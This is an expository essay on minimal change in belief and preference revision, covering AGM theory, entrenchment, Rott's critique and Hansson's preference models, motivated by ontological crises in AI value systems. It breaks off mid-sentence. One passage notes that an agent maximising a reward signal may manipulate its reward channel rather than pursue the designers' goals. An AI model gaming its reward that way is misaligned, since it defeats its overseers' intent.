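# Minimal change as a rule for revising values when a world model changes

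## What is there to revise when an agent's picture of the world changes?

Belief revision theory is a branch of logic and philosophy that studies how an agent should change its beliefs when it learns something that conflicts with them. In this literature, an agent is any person or machine that holds beliefs and acts on preferences. The theory developed in the 1980s around the idea of minimal change. Under this idea, the agent should accept the new information and give up only what it must to make its beliefs consistent again. Suppose a woman believes that the corner shop is open, and that its lights are on whenever it is open. She walks past and sees that the lights are off. She has to give up one of those two beliefs, but she can keep her belief about the price of milk.

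New information can upset values as well as beliefs. Usually the effect is small, as when a forecast of rain makes a picnic less attractive. Occasionally it removes the concepts someone used to frame her values. To ask properly whether minimal change can serve as a rule for values in such cases, we need a way to describe both the values and the picture of the world they depend on.

### Preferences, utilities and desirabilities

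A preference compares two options, as when an agent prefers X to Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that preferences are evaluations, unlike judgements of fact, and that they belong to somebody, unlike the claim that X is better than Y whoever is judging. A preference ordering ranks an agent's options, and theorists usually require it to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. It is transitive if an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C.

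Both conditions can be disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, and most decision theorists ask only that an agent with gaps in its ordering could fill them coherently. A well-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she prefers. If she starts with A, she will pay to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, ending up with the same stamp and 30 cents less. A critic can reject the assumption that she will always pay something for a preferred swap, however much she has already spent. But the argument explains why theorists treat a cycle of preferences as the counterpart of a contradiction among beliefs, and why they want revised preferences to contain no cycles.

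A utility function assigns numbers to options, with higher numbers for preferred ones. If only the order matters, any numbers in the right order will work, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C can be described by 3, 2, 1 or by 100, 7, 0. Recording how strong the preferences are also requires looking at gambles. If the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then B's value must lie exactly halfway between theirs. The values 3, 2, 1 still fit, but 100, 7, 0 do not. Doubling the first set and adding 5 gives 11, 9, 7, which also fit. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences over options and gambles, so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b. Such utility functions are said to be unique up to positive scaling and the addition of a constant. Similarly, on the Celsius scale the step from 41 to 43 degrees equals the step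 from 27 to 29, but the zero is a convention. Utility in this sense records only preferences, not amounts of pleasure, which is what economists once used the word for.

Many preferences concern things with uncertain outcomes, such as taking a trip. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey therefore assigned values to propositions. A desirability function gives each proposition the average utility of the possible worlds in which it is true, weighted by how probable each world is if the proposition holds. Suppose a trip to Florida is worth 10 in good weather and −10 in a hurricane, and staying at home is worth 2. If the traveller thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hurricane, the trip's desirability is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, so she prefers to go. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, points out that on the most common reading, desirabilities can be rescaled in the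 same ways as utilities and have no meaningful zero.

### What happens in an ontological crisis

An agent's ontology is the set of objects, states and properties that its world model uses to describe the world. (In metaphysics, the word means the study of what exists.) The ontology of a sailor's tide table, for example, includes heights and times but not water molecules. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces its ontology and, as a result, its old preferences or utility function are no longer well defined.

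The standard example comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). An agent taught classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. The utility of a state depends on the region's temperature, and therefore on how the atoms there move. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. The new model's ontology may not refer to atoms at all, in which case the agent cannot find the atoms whose motion is supposed to determine the temperature.

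The old utility function is a map U: O₀ → ℝ from the states of the old ontology O₀ to the real numbers. The agent now believes in a different ontology, O₁, whose states are not inputs of U, so U does not rank them. This differs from indifference, which ranks two options as equally good. Preference orderings have the same limitation, because each is defined only over a specified set of options.

De Blanc observes that an agent would not be very powerful if it avoided the problem by keeping its first ontology permanently. Its designers could instead define its utility over its own sensory inputs, which remain the same kind of thing whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, takes this approach by trying to maximise the values it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designers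 care about changes in the world, the reward is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may find ways to manipulate the reward. He proposes a mathematical map that converts the utility function from the old model to the new one.

People go through something similar. LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and must rebuild goals that came from one view of life to suit another. The temperature case is gentler. De Blanc's picture of quantum theory is rough, but physicists who use the theory still speak of temperature, and most readers will feel sure that the agent should go on keeping the region warm. A blog post, *Ontological Crises* (2018), complains that descriptions of these crises typically use examples where it seems fairly obvious how humans would want to resolve them. The complaint is fair, because when the right answer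 is obvious, readers can supply it from their own sense of what matters, and a proposed rule can look better than it is.

### Three triggers of value change

Lang and van der Torre (2008) noted in *From Belief Change to Preference Change* that people mean several things by "preference change". They settled on the meaning they found most natural, in which an agent's preferences evolve after it learns a new fact. It helps to sort the cases by what triggers the change.

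An agent may form a new belief using concepts she already has. The traveller hears a forecast and now puts the chance of a hurricane at 60 per cent. The desirability of the trip falls to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2, below the 2 for staying at home, so she now prefers to stay. Yet she values sunshine and hurricanes exactly as before. In Jeffrey's model, once an agent has learned that A is true, the new desirability of any X equals the old desirability of A and X together. The utilities of individual worlds stay the same, so her basic values need no revision. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that a wide range of apparent changes of taste, including addiction and fashion, result from changes in information, prices and income, while the underlying preferences stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that every case will fit, partly because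 models of this type work only under fairly strong constraints.

The trigger may instead be a new preference, again in the old vocabulary. In an example from Grüne-Yanoff, someone prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi to a Chinese one. After sampling both menus, she comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan. Grüne-Yanoff calls this a pure preference change, since no belief about the world has driven it. But if she keeps both earlier preferences, she has a cycle, like the stamp collector, so she must give up at least one of them.

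The agent may also get a new vocabulary, as the temperature agent does. Unlike in the other cases, the options themselves change. The traveller still compares Florida with home, and the diner still ranks the same three restaurants, but the quantum model contains no state that the old utility function ranked.

It is sometimes hard to tell a new belief from a new vocabulary, and the loss of faith is a borderline case. A believer already understands the sentence "There is no God." If she had ranked the possible godless worlds, say by how much kindness they contain, then losing her faith is a larger version of the traveller's change of belief, and she can still use the old ranking. If she never ranked them, or ranked them only by what God would think of them, she has no preferences among them to use. A workable test is whether the old vocabulary can express what the agent has learned and whether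 the old values already cover it, and the temperature agent fails both parts.

Belief revision theory was built to handle new beliefs expressed in a language the agent already has. Its dominant version, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the theory represents what an agent believes by a set of sentences in a formal language. A revision is a function that takes this set and one more sentence of the language, the input, and yields a new set. This covers only the beliefs in the traveller's case, and her desirabilities then follow by averaging. Later logicians, including Sven Ove Hansson, adapted the theory to the diner's case by letting the input be a sentence such as "Chinese is better than Afghan". Both uses keep the language fixed. An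 agent that replaces its ontology changes the language itself, and the standard theory has no operation for that.

### Keeping as much as the new ontology allows

The proposal under test extends minimal change to this remaining case. An agent that replaces its ontology should keep as much of its old values as the new ontology allows. Grüne-Yanoff describes how minimal-change methods work when the options are fixed. They represent the agent's state of mind as a formal structure that obeys certain constraints, such as transitivity. They then introduce a local change, such as a single new preference, and adjust the rest so that the structure includes the change, obeys the constraints, and stays as similar as possible to what it was. In an ontological crisis the change is no longer local, since it replaces everything that the ordering was about, so far more of the result depends on the requirement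 to stay similar.

Three restaurants allow six strict rankings. The new preference for Chinese over Afghan rules out three of them, leaving three to choose among by similarity to the old ranking. The temperature agent is much less constrained. Its old goal shares no options with any goal it could frame in quantum terms, so no new goal contradicts the old one. It could, without inconsistency, adopt the goal of making the region as cold as possible. Any objection to this has to come from the demand to preserve the old values, so that demand needs definite content.

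One doubt is that there is no agreed measure of how much of the old values a revision keeps, even when the options stay the same. Suppose someone ranks four options A, B, C, D in that order, then moves A from the top to the bottom. Counted by options, this is the smallest possible change, because only one option has a new value. Counted by pairs, it is considerable, because three of the six comparisons have reversed. Grüne-Yanoff uses this case to show that reasonable measures of similarity disagree about which revision is closest. Utilities add another problem because they can be rescaled without changing the preferences they represent. The values 3, 2, 1 and 11, 9, 7 represent identical preferences, yet adding up the differences between them gives 8 + 7 + 6 = 21, so a measure that uses the numbers must first put both functions on a common scale. All these measures also compare two rankings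 of the same options. When the agent's ontology changes, there are two sets of options, and someone must decide which new option corresponds to which old one before anyone can count what has survived.

The other doubt is about what is worth keeping, since an old description may contain accidents of how the old model divided up the world or how somebody wrote the values down. Some are easy to set aside. De Blanc requires that a translation between ontologies depend only on the structure of the two models, so the labels on the states make no difference. Other accidents are harder to set aside. In classical physics, the average kinetic energy of a body's atoms is proportional to its absolute temperature, so "hold the temperature steady" and "hold the average kinetic energy steady" are the same goal. In quantum physics, this proportionality fails at low temperatures, and the atoms of a crystal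 keep some kinetic energy even at absolute zero, so the two phrases describe different goals. One may be what the designers wanted and the other a by-product of the physics they knew, but the old utility function fits both equally well because they were equivalent in the old ontology.

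## How does belief revision theory define the smallest change, and does it require it?

The advice to change one's beliefs as little as possible is older than the formal theory, and logicians usually trace it to the philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) compared everything we believe, from casual geography to the laws of logic, to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an experience conflicts with our beliefs, we have to change some of them, but the experience does not determine which. We can keep any statement if we change enough of the others, for instance by claiming to have hallucinated. In practice, someone who sees something unexpected on Elm Street revises her belief about whether there are brick houses there, not her beliefs about physics. Quine attributed this to "our natural tendency to disturb the total system as little as possible".

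Quine (1992), in *Pursuit of Truth*, treated minimal change as a rule, which he called the "maxim of minimum mutilation". Suppose some mineralogists find a pink crystal, and one of them guesses its chemical composition. Together with accepted chemistry, the guess implies that the crystal will give off hydrogen sulphide when heated above 180°C. They heat it and smell nothing, so they look for a sentence to drop from the guess or the chemistry. They consider only the sentences that the prediction depended on, and drop the one that seems most suspect or least crucial to their overall theory. If the remaining sentences still imply the false prediction, they either restore that sentence and try another, or drop both. They spare mathematics because every branch of science uses it, so changing it would disrupt them all.

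Despite his maxim of minimum mutilation, Quine held that a scientist will accept a very large disturbance for a big gain in simplicity. Limiting disturbance and seeking simplicity both serve the further aim of predicting future observations. He also held in 1951 that questions about what exists are on a par with questions of natural science, so his account covers changes of ontology too. But he never said how to measure a mutilation, and he left it to the scientist to judge which sentence is least crucial.

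### Removing a belief

AGM replaces Quine's fabric with a set of sentences called a belief set. Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of a set of sentences A. A belief set K contains all its own consequences, so K = Cn(K). No real person believes everything that follows from her beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Isaac Levi therefore took a belief set to contain what someone is committed to believing, whether or not she has worked it out.

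The theory has three operations. Expansion, written K + p, adds the sentence p and everything that follows from K and p together, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and adds nothing. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it. If p is consistent with K, the agent can just expand K. Parikh notes in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* that the problem is harder when p is inconsistent with K.

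The woman outside the corner shop has this problem. Let S be "the shop is open" and L be "the lights are on". She believes S, and she believes S → L, that the lights are on if the shop is open, so she is committed to L as well. If we count equivalent sentences as one, she believes eight sentences in this small language: S ∧ L, S, L, S ↔ L, S → L, L → S, S ∨ L and the tautology. L → S is included because, in this logic, a conditional is true whenever its second half is true. Now she sees that the lights are off, so she has to remove L before she can add ¬L.

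Crossing out L alone will not do, because S and S → L together bring it back. She needs a part of K that does not imply L and from which she has removed nothing unnecessarily. A remainder is a subset of K that does not imply L, but would imply it if she put back any other sentence of K. There are two remainders here:

- Cn({S}), which contains S, S ∨ L, L → S and the tautology
- Cn({S ↔ L}), which contains S ↔ L, S → L, L → S and the tautology.

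Each keeps four of her eight sentences. With one, she still believes the shop is open but loses the rule about the lights. With the other, she keeps the rule but has no view on whether the shop is open.

Logic does not choose between them, so AGM adds a selection function, γ, which picks out the best remainders. If K ⊥ p is the set of all remainders, the contraction is whatever the selected ones have in common:

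K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ p)

If p is a tautology, there are no remainders and K stays as it is. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, introduced this operation, partial meet contraction, after earlier work on contractions that always keep a single remainder. To get from contraction to revision, they used a rule now called the Levi identity:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The agent first removes the negation of the new sentence and then adds the new sentence. The woman can reach three different results, depending on which remainders she selects.

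| Remainders she selects | What she keeps when she removes L | What she believes after adding ¬L |
|---|---|---|
| Cn({S}) | The shop is open | The shop is open with its lights off |
| Cn({S ↔ L}) | The shop is open if and only if the lights are on | The shop is closed and its lights are off |
| Both | If the lights are on, the shop is open | The lights are off |

In the last case she has no view about whether the shop is open, because she can infer nothing about this from the sentence she kept once she knows that the lights are off.

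### The six postulates

The same theory can start from conditions that any reasonable contraction should meet, without mentioning remainders. There are six basic ones.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | The result is again a belief set |
| Success | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ K ÷ p | Unless p is a tautology, the agent stops believing it |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | She gains no new beliefs |
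| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | If she did not believe p, nothing changes |
| Extensionality | If p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K ÷ p = K ÷ q | Equivalent sentences get the same treatment |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | If she removes p and then adds it back, she regains all her old beliefs |

AGM's central theorem is that an operation satisfies all six postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction. Only Recovery limits how much the agent loses when she gives up a belief. Without it, she could discard everything except the tautologies whenever she gave up a belief, and the other five postulates would still hold. All three of the woman's contractions satisfy Recovery because they keep the sentence L → S. If she later learns that the lights are on, she can infer S again from that sentence.

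The basic postulates allow a selection function to favour one sort of remainder when the agent removes p and quite another when she removes q. Requiring the function to always pick the best remainders on a single transitive ranking corresponds to adding two postulates about conjunctions. Under conjunctive overlap, the agent keeps a belief when removing p ∧ q if she would keep it when removing p and also when removing q. Under conjunctive inclusion, if she loses p when removing p ∧ q, then every belief she keeps is one she would also keep when removing p.

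### Entrenchment and spheres

Ranking whole remainders is awkward, and it seems more natural to rank single beliefs by how firmly the agent holds them. Peter Gärdenfors proposed that an agent should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, so that laws of nature would normally outlast isolated facts. With David Makinson, he developed this in 1988 into a theory of epistemic entrenchment. Let p ≤ q mean that p is at most as entrenched as q, and p < q that it is strictly less entrenched. There are five postulates:

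- Transitivity: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- Dominance: if p implies q, then p ≤ q. An agent cannot give up q without giving up p, so she cannot hold on to p more firmly.
- Conjunctiveness: either p ≤ p ∧ q or q ≤ p ∧ q. An agent who gives up a conjunction has to give up at least one of its halves.
- Minimality: if K is consistent, then p is not in K if and only if p ≤ q for every q. Sentences the agent does not believe share the lowest place.
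- Maximality: if q ≤ p for every q, then p is a tautology.

Together, Dominance and Conjunctiveness make a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched conjunct. Adding Transitivity makes the ordering complete, so the agent can compare any two sentences.

An entrenchment ordering determines a contraction. If p is not a tautology, an agent giving up p keeps a belief q if and only if p < (p ∨ q). Rott remarks in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* that the disjunction makes this rule hard to understand. But p ∨ q is equivalent to "if p is false, then q is true", so the agent keeps q when she holds that conditional more firmly than she holds p.

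Suppose the woman is surer of how the shop works than of whether it is open today. Her beliefs S, L, S ∧ L and S ∨ L then have an entrenchment of 1, and S → L, L → S and S ↔ L have an entrenchment of 2. Tautologies get 3, and anything she does not believe gets 0. When she removes L, she loses S, because L ∨ S is no more entrenched than L. She keeps S → L, because L ∨ (S → L) is equivalent to S → L, which has an entrenchment of 2. She is left with Cn({S ↔ L}), adds ¬L, and concludes that the shop is closed.

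Adam Grove showed in 1988 how to draw the same process. A possible world settles the truth of every sentence, so with two letters there are four worlds. A belief set corresponds to the worlds where all its beliefs are true. For the woman, that is only the world where the shop is open and lit. Grove placed these worlds at the centre of nested spheres, with less plausible worlds further out. To revise by p, the agent finds the smallest sphere containing any worlds where p is true, and moves to all the worlds in that sphere where p is true. To contract by p, she keeps her original worlds and adds the closest ones where p is false. In the woman's case, the next sphere adds the world where the shop is closed and dark, and the outermost adds the other two. The closest world with the lights off is therefore the one where the shop is closed. A sentence's entrenchment number is how far out she must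 go to find a world where it is false.

Entrenchment, spheres and partial meet contraction with a transitive ranking yield exactly the same operations. Grove's spheres give the clearest sense in which AGM revision is minimal, since the agent moves to the closest worlds that fit the new information. But the agent supplies the spheres. The postulates do not determine which worlds are close, just as they did not determine whether the woman should be surer of the rule or of the shop's being open. *Reason maintenance and belief revision* presents this as deliberate, describing the axioms as a way to capture conservative revision without committing to any particular measure of the size of a change. Lindström and Rabinowicz generalised Grove's approach so that an agent may have several equally reasonable revisions.

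### Losing as little as possible

If the only aim were to lose as little as possible, the agent should always keep a single remainder. Each remainder is already as large as it can be, and keeping only what several have in common would lose more. Logicians call this maxichoice contraction, and it has a strange consequence.

Let R stand for "it is raining in Lima", a question on which the woman has no opinion. Since she believes L, she is committed to both L ∨ R and L ∨ ¬R. Together these imply L, so to remove L she must drop at least one of them. But a remainder always contains one of the two, because dropping both would be an unnecessary loss. When she adds ¬L, she can then infer R or infer ¬R, depending on which disjunction she kept. So seeing that a shop is dark gives her a firm belief about the weather in Lima, and by the same reasoning a belief about everything else. Alchourrón and Makinson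 proved this in 1982, and it is a good reason to let a contraction be the common part of several remainders. At the other extreme, full meet contraction keeps only what all the remainders have in common. An agent who uses it to revise by something she disbelieved ends up with only the new sentence and its consequences.

Partial meet contraction can avoid both extremes, but it always satisfies Recovery, and Recovery has counterexamples. Suppose a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Then a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery requires her to believe again in both the son and the daughter, but it seems reasonable for her to accept only that Cleopatra had a child.

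The trouble comes from the conditional "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which she was committed to while she believed in the son. Removing the belief in a child did not force her to drop this conditional, so under Recovery she keeps it, although its only support was the novel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme case. Someone believes that George is a mass murderer, then learns something that makes her give up the belief that he is a criminal, and so also the belief that he is a mass murderer. If she later learns that he is a shoplifter, it follows that he is a criminal, and under Recovery she must also believe again that he is a mass murderer.

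Dropping Recovery without a replacement leaves no protection against needless losses, so logicians have looked for one. One candidate, core-retainment, lets the agent drop a belief only if it contributes in some way to her commitment to p. On belief sets this implies Recovery, even though it looks weaker. Another, severe withdrawal, changes the entrenchment rule so that the agent keeps q only if p < q. Then, for any two beliefs that are not tautologies, there is at least one she cannot remove without losing the other. This would hold even for a scholar's beliefs that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. According to the encyclopedia, the search for a plausible contraction on belief sets without Recovery is still open. Contraction on belief bases avoids the problem, but its result depends on which sentences the agent holds in their own right.

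Even if Recovery were acceptable, it would do little to make revisions small. When the woman selected both remainders, her contraction satisfied Recovery because she kept L → S, but that sentence became useless once she added ¬L. Rott points out that, in general, whatever Recovery saves in a contraction is lost when the contraction is only a step towards a revision.

The AGM postulates for revision do not require the smallest change. Suppose an agent simply adds p when it is consistent with her beliefs, but keeps only p and its consequences when it contradicts them. If the woman revises in this way, seeing that the lights are off makes her forget the price of milk and everything else she knew about the world. This operation satisfies the postulates. Four of the six basic ones do not refer to the agent's earlier beliefs: Closure requires the result to be a belief set, Success requires it to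 contain p, Consistency requires it to be consistent whenever p is, and Extensionality requires equivalent inputs to have the same effect. Vacuity requires her to keep her old beliefs, but only when p does not contradict them. Inclusion requires K ∗ p to be part of K + p, but if p contradicts K, then K + p contains every sentence in the language, so Inclusion rules out nothing.

In Grove's picture, the forgetful agent has a single sphere around her current beliefs and counts every world outside it as equally far away. In terms of entrenchment, she holds all her beliefs except the tautologies equally firmly. Both orderings are legitimate, so the two extra postulates about conjunctions do not exclude her either. She does move to the closest worlds, but her ordering draws too few distinctions between worlds to save anything.

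### Rott's two dogmas

Rott thinks cases like this show that the theory was never based on minimal change. He collects statements by Gärdenfors, Makinson and others who presented minimal change as the main idea behind AGM, and finds two principles in them. One is that an agent who accepts new information should change her old beliefs as little as possible. The other is that, when she has a choice, she should give up her least entrenched beliefs. Rott calls both dogmas because researchers (himself included, he says) recited them without following them.

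Rott's argument against the principle of least change starts from the most obvious way to compare revisions. Each candidate revision has a list of all the sentences on which the old and new belief sets differ, whether the agent lost or gained them. One revision is smaller than another if its list is a proper part of the other's. Rott proves that when the new sentence p contradicts the old belief set K, no revision by p is smaller than any other in this sense.

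To prove this, suppose K contains ¬p, and let K′ and K″ be two different consistent belief sets that contain p. One of them contains a sentence the other lacks, so let q be in K″ but not in K′. The sentence ¬p ∨ q is in K, since K contains ¬p, and in K″, since K″ contains q. But it is not in K′, because together with p it would imply q. So K′ has lost an old belief that K″ keeps. Meanwhile, p ∧ q is in K″ but in neither K nor K′, so K″ has gained a belief that K′ has not. Therefore neither set's list of differences from K contains the other's.

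The woman's three revisions show the trade-off. If she concludes either that the shop is open in the dark or that it is closed, she loses four of her eight sentences and gains four new ones. If she concludes only that the lights are off, she loses six and gains two. Each revision differs from her old belief set by eight sentences, so even counting produces a tie. The totals are equal here because her old beliefs settled whether S and L were true, and with other belief sets they can differ. Rott concludes that the principle gives bad advice on either reading. If every revision is minimal, the principle permits any of them. If she cautiously accepts only what all of them have in common, she forgets everything except the new information.

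Rott argues against the principle about entrenchment with a case that uses two sentence letters, which we can read as statements about the weather and a friend. Suppose a man believes that it is not raining and that his friend Anna is indoors. He is not very sure about Anna, since she may have gone out in the dry weather. He is more confident that it is not raining, and most confident that if it is raining, Anna is indoors. Because he believes that it is not raining, he is also committed to the conditional "if Anna is indoors, it is not raining".

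Now he learns that it is raining. The belief that Anna is indoors and the conditional together imply that it is dry, so he must give up at least one of them. The belief about Anna has an entrenchment of 1, because it is false in the closest alternative world, where it is dry and she is out. The conditional has an entrenchment of 2, because it first fails in the next closest world, where it is raining and she is in. According to the principle, he should give up the belief about Anna, but under the AGM rules he keeps it and gives up the conditional. This is clearly right, because he would expect her to stay in when it rains. The example is therefore no objection to the AGM rules, and Rott's criticism is that the principle misdescribes them. He also shows that the pattern is common. It arises whenever the new information contradicts something above the lowest level of entrenchment and the agent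 does not forget everything else. The principle does hold in the special case where the two beliefs together are equivalent to the sentence the agent has to remove.

Defenders of minimal change may point to contraction, where the agent only loses beliefs, so a smaller loss is easy to define. Rott answers that a smaller loss in the contraction does not mean a smaller change overall, because an agent who keeps more old beliefs before adding p will also draw more new conclusions from them afterwards. Defenders may also suggest counting only the loss of true beliefs, but minimising that loss again produces an agent with an opinion on every question, as in the case of the rain in Lima.

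Another reply is to make the entrenchment ordering, or Grove's spheres, part of the agent's state of mind, and to require minimal change in the ordering itself. Rott and Craig Boutilier each developed a version of this, but it handles sequences of revisions badly. Suppose someone with no beliefs learns that Fred is a bird, then that Fred is red, and then that Fred is not a bird. She stops believing that Fred is red. This happens because she accepts new information only at the lowest level of entrenchment, so she gives it up first when later information conflicts with her beliefs. For the same reason, someone who believes that Barney is French or Flemish, and who learns that he is not French and then that he is not Flemish, will conclude that he is French. She gives up her newer belief that he is not French in order to keep the older disjunction.

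The best reply appeals to the theorems linking the postulates to orderings. Every operation that satisfies the full set of postulates can be represented as moving to the closest worlds under some ordering, so in that sense every such agent makes the smallest change available. Rott objects that an ordering constructed in a proof need not measure closeness. Mathematically, one could just as well reverse it and send the agent to the most distant worlds. He adds that the procedures put treating ties equally ahead of keeping as much as possible, which is why they allow for the forgetful agent. His objection is strongest against anyone who hopes to derive a standard of smallness from the postulates alone. It is weaker where the agent has independent reasons for an ordering, as the woman does if she knows from experience that a dark shop is usually closed. The theory then specifies exactly how to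 use the ordering, but she still has to supply it. Rott's claim is about what the existing theories are built on, and he takes no position on whether agents ought to be conservative.

### Relevance and Pareto-minimal change

A more modest response is to add the missing protection as a further postulate. Rohit Parikh proposed in 1999 that revising by p should affect only beliefs that share a subject matter with p, and he defined subject matter in terms of vocabulary. Suppose someone believes that the shop is open if and only if its lights are on, and that milk costs two euros, but has no view about whether the shop is open now. Her beliefs split into two parts with no vocabulary in common, one about the shop and its lights and the other about milk. If she learns something about the shop and its lights that contradicts the first part, the postulate requires her to keep her belief about milk.

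This works in general only if there is a definite way to divide any belief set. Parikh proved for finite cases that every set of sentences has a unique finest splitting into parts with no letters in common. Kourousias and Makinson, in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance*, extended the proof to infinite sets. Partial meet revision can violate Parikh's condition, as the forgetful agent does, but Kourousias and Makinson also showed how to modify AGM operations to satisfy it.

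Parikh's condition would save the woman's belief about the price of milk, but it would also require her to conclude that the shop is open in the dark. She began by believing S, S → L and M, which give the same belief set as S, L and M held as three unrelated facts. The finest splitting of that set therefore puts each letter in its own part. Since ¬L uses only the letter L, the condition requires her to keep S as well as M. The belief set doesn't show that she connected the lights with the opening hours by a rule, so nothing in it makes S relevant to ¬L. The splitting also depends on which letters the language has, which matters if the agent is about to replace her vocabulary. Shared vocabulary is at best a rough guide to whether one sentence bears on another. Parsia, who examines theories of topicality in belief revision, gives the example of a conference panel with three papers on Kant.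 All of them may be on topic even though no sentence in one bears on the truth of a sentence in another.

In *Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle*, Schulte (2001) asks what minimal change would amount to if it really were the goal. He treats adding beliefs and retracting them as two separate kinds of change. One revision is a greater change than another if it is greater in one of these respects and at least as great in the other. A revision is Pareto-minimal if it contains the new information and no other revision containing that information is a smaller change.

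In Schulte's example, a cognitive scientist believes only that if the AI system SOAR is not intelligent, then no machine is. She then learns that SOAR is not intelligent. If she keeps her old belief, she retracts nothing but has to add the conclusion that no machine is intelligent. If she drops it, she loses a belief but avoids that conclusion. Both revisions are Pareto-minimal, since the first retracts less and the second adds less. AGM allows only the first, because the new information is consistent with her old belief, and Vacuity then requires her to add it without retracting anything.

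Schulte proves that a revision is Pareto-minimal exactly when it meets three conditions. It must imply the new sentence p, add nothing that doesn't follow from the old beliefs together with p, and leave the old beliefs unchanged if they already implied p. When p contradicts the old beliefs, everything follows from the two together, so the second condition excludes nothing. Every belief set containing p then counts as a minimal change, including the one that contains only p and its consequences. This agrees with Rott's result, although Rott was attacking minimal change and Schulte was trying to define it. Giving priority to avoiding retractions and requiring the result to be consistent leaves only complete belief sets, which contain either q or its negation for every sentence q.

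Schulte obtains a more useful result for belief bases. An agent can add one sentence to her base without counting all its consequences as further additions, so minimizing additions no longer conflicts with minimizing removals. A consistent revision is Pareto-minimal exactly when the agent removes just enough basic beliefs to make the rest consistent with p and then adds p. If the woman's basic beliefs are S, S → L and M, and she sees that the lights are off, she gives up either S or S → L, but not both, and keeps M in either case.

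## How are these methods applied to preferences over fixed options?

To apply belief revision to preferences, logicians replace factual sentences with sentences that compare options. The basic one is A ≽ B, "A is at least as good as B". An agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if she accepts A ≽ B and rejects B ≽ A. She is indifferent if she accepts both. Transitivity constrains preferences as logical consequence constrains beliefs. The diner prefers the Afghan restaurant (A) to the Bangladeshi one (B), and the Bangladeshi one to the Chinese one (C), which commits her to A ≻ C. She therefore cannot give up A ≻ C without giving up at least one of the other two preferences.

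### Hansson's preference models

Sven Ove Hansson developed this approach in a 1995 article and in his book *The Structure of Values and Norms* (2001). According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on the book, he represents an agent's preferences as a set of sentences, which can be complex, and adapts the AGM techniques to these sets. A complex sentence might be "either A ≻ B or B ≻ C", which an agent can accept without deciding which half is true.

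In Grüne-Yanoff's account, a preference relation is a set of ordered pairs of options. The sentence A ≽ B is true in a relation if the pair ⟨A, B⟩ belongs to it, and false otherwise. A preference model is a set of these relations, and the agent accepts only the sentences that are true in all of them. The agent is undecided about any comparison that is true in some relations in the model and false in others. Relations therefore have the same role as possible worlds in Grove's account of belief.

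To adopt a new preference, the agent looks for a model that includes it and is as similar as possible to her old one. Hansson compares two relations by their symmetric difference, the set of pairs that belong to only one of them. He allows any numerical measure that scores a set higher than each of its proper subsets, and the simplest is the number of pairs. The diner has the pairs ⟨A, B⟩, ⟨B, C⟩ and ⟨A, C⟩, and now comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. Changing to the order B, C, A removes two pairs and adds two, which gives a difference of 4. Changing to C, A, B also gives 4. The complete reversal C, B, A gives 6, so Hansson's method excludes it.

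Hansson introduced prioritised revision to deal with the remaining tie. The agent marks some preferences as the last to be changed and compares the candidates on those first, looking at the rest only if the candidates are still tied. If the diner marks A ≻ B, she ends up with C, A, B, and if she marks B ≻ C, she ends up with B, C, A. If she marks neither, she could keep both rankings in her model. She would then have no settled view about where the Bangladeshi restaurant belongs, but she would still accept that either A ≻ B or B ≻ C, since one of them holds in each ranking. That disjunction is all that remains of her old preferences, and it rules out the complete reversal.

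### Counting the preferences an agent gives up

*Efficient minimal preference change*, by Alechina, Liu and Logan, uses a much simpler language so that a computer can find the smallest change quickly. A preference set can say only that one option is better than another, that two options are equally good, or that two options are incomparable. The language has no "and", "or" or "not". "Better than" and "equally good" are transitive, and at most one of the three relations can hold between any two options. An agent may also have no view about a pair.

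They leave out a rule that many readers would expect: if A and B are equally good and C is better than B, then C is better than A. They do so partly because they have no efficient algorithm for a system with such mixed rules, and partly because people compare things by different criteria. Someone may find ice cream and sorbet equally nice and prefer fruit salad to ice cream because it's healthier, yet have no opinion on whether fruit salad is healthier than sorbet.

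A minimal contraction of a preference set S by a preference p is a subset of S from which p does not follow, and which contains at least as many preferences as any other such subset. The number an agent must remove to give up A ≻ B is the number of options ranked between A and B, plus one:

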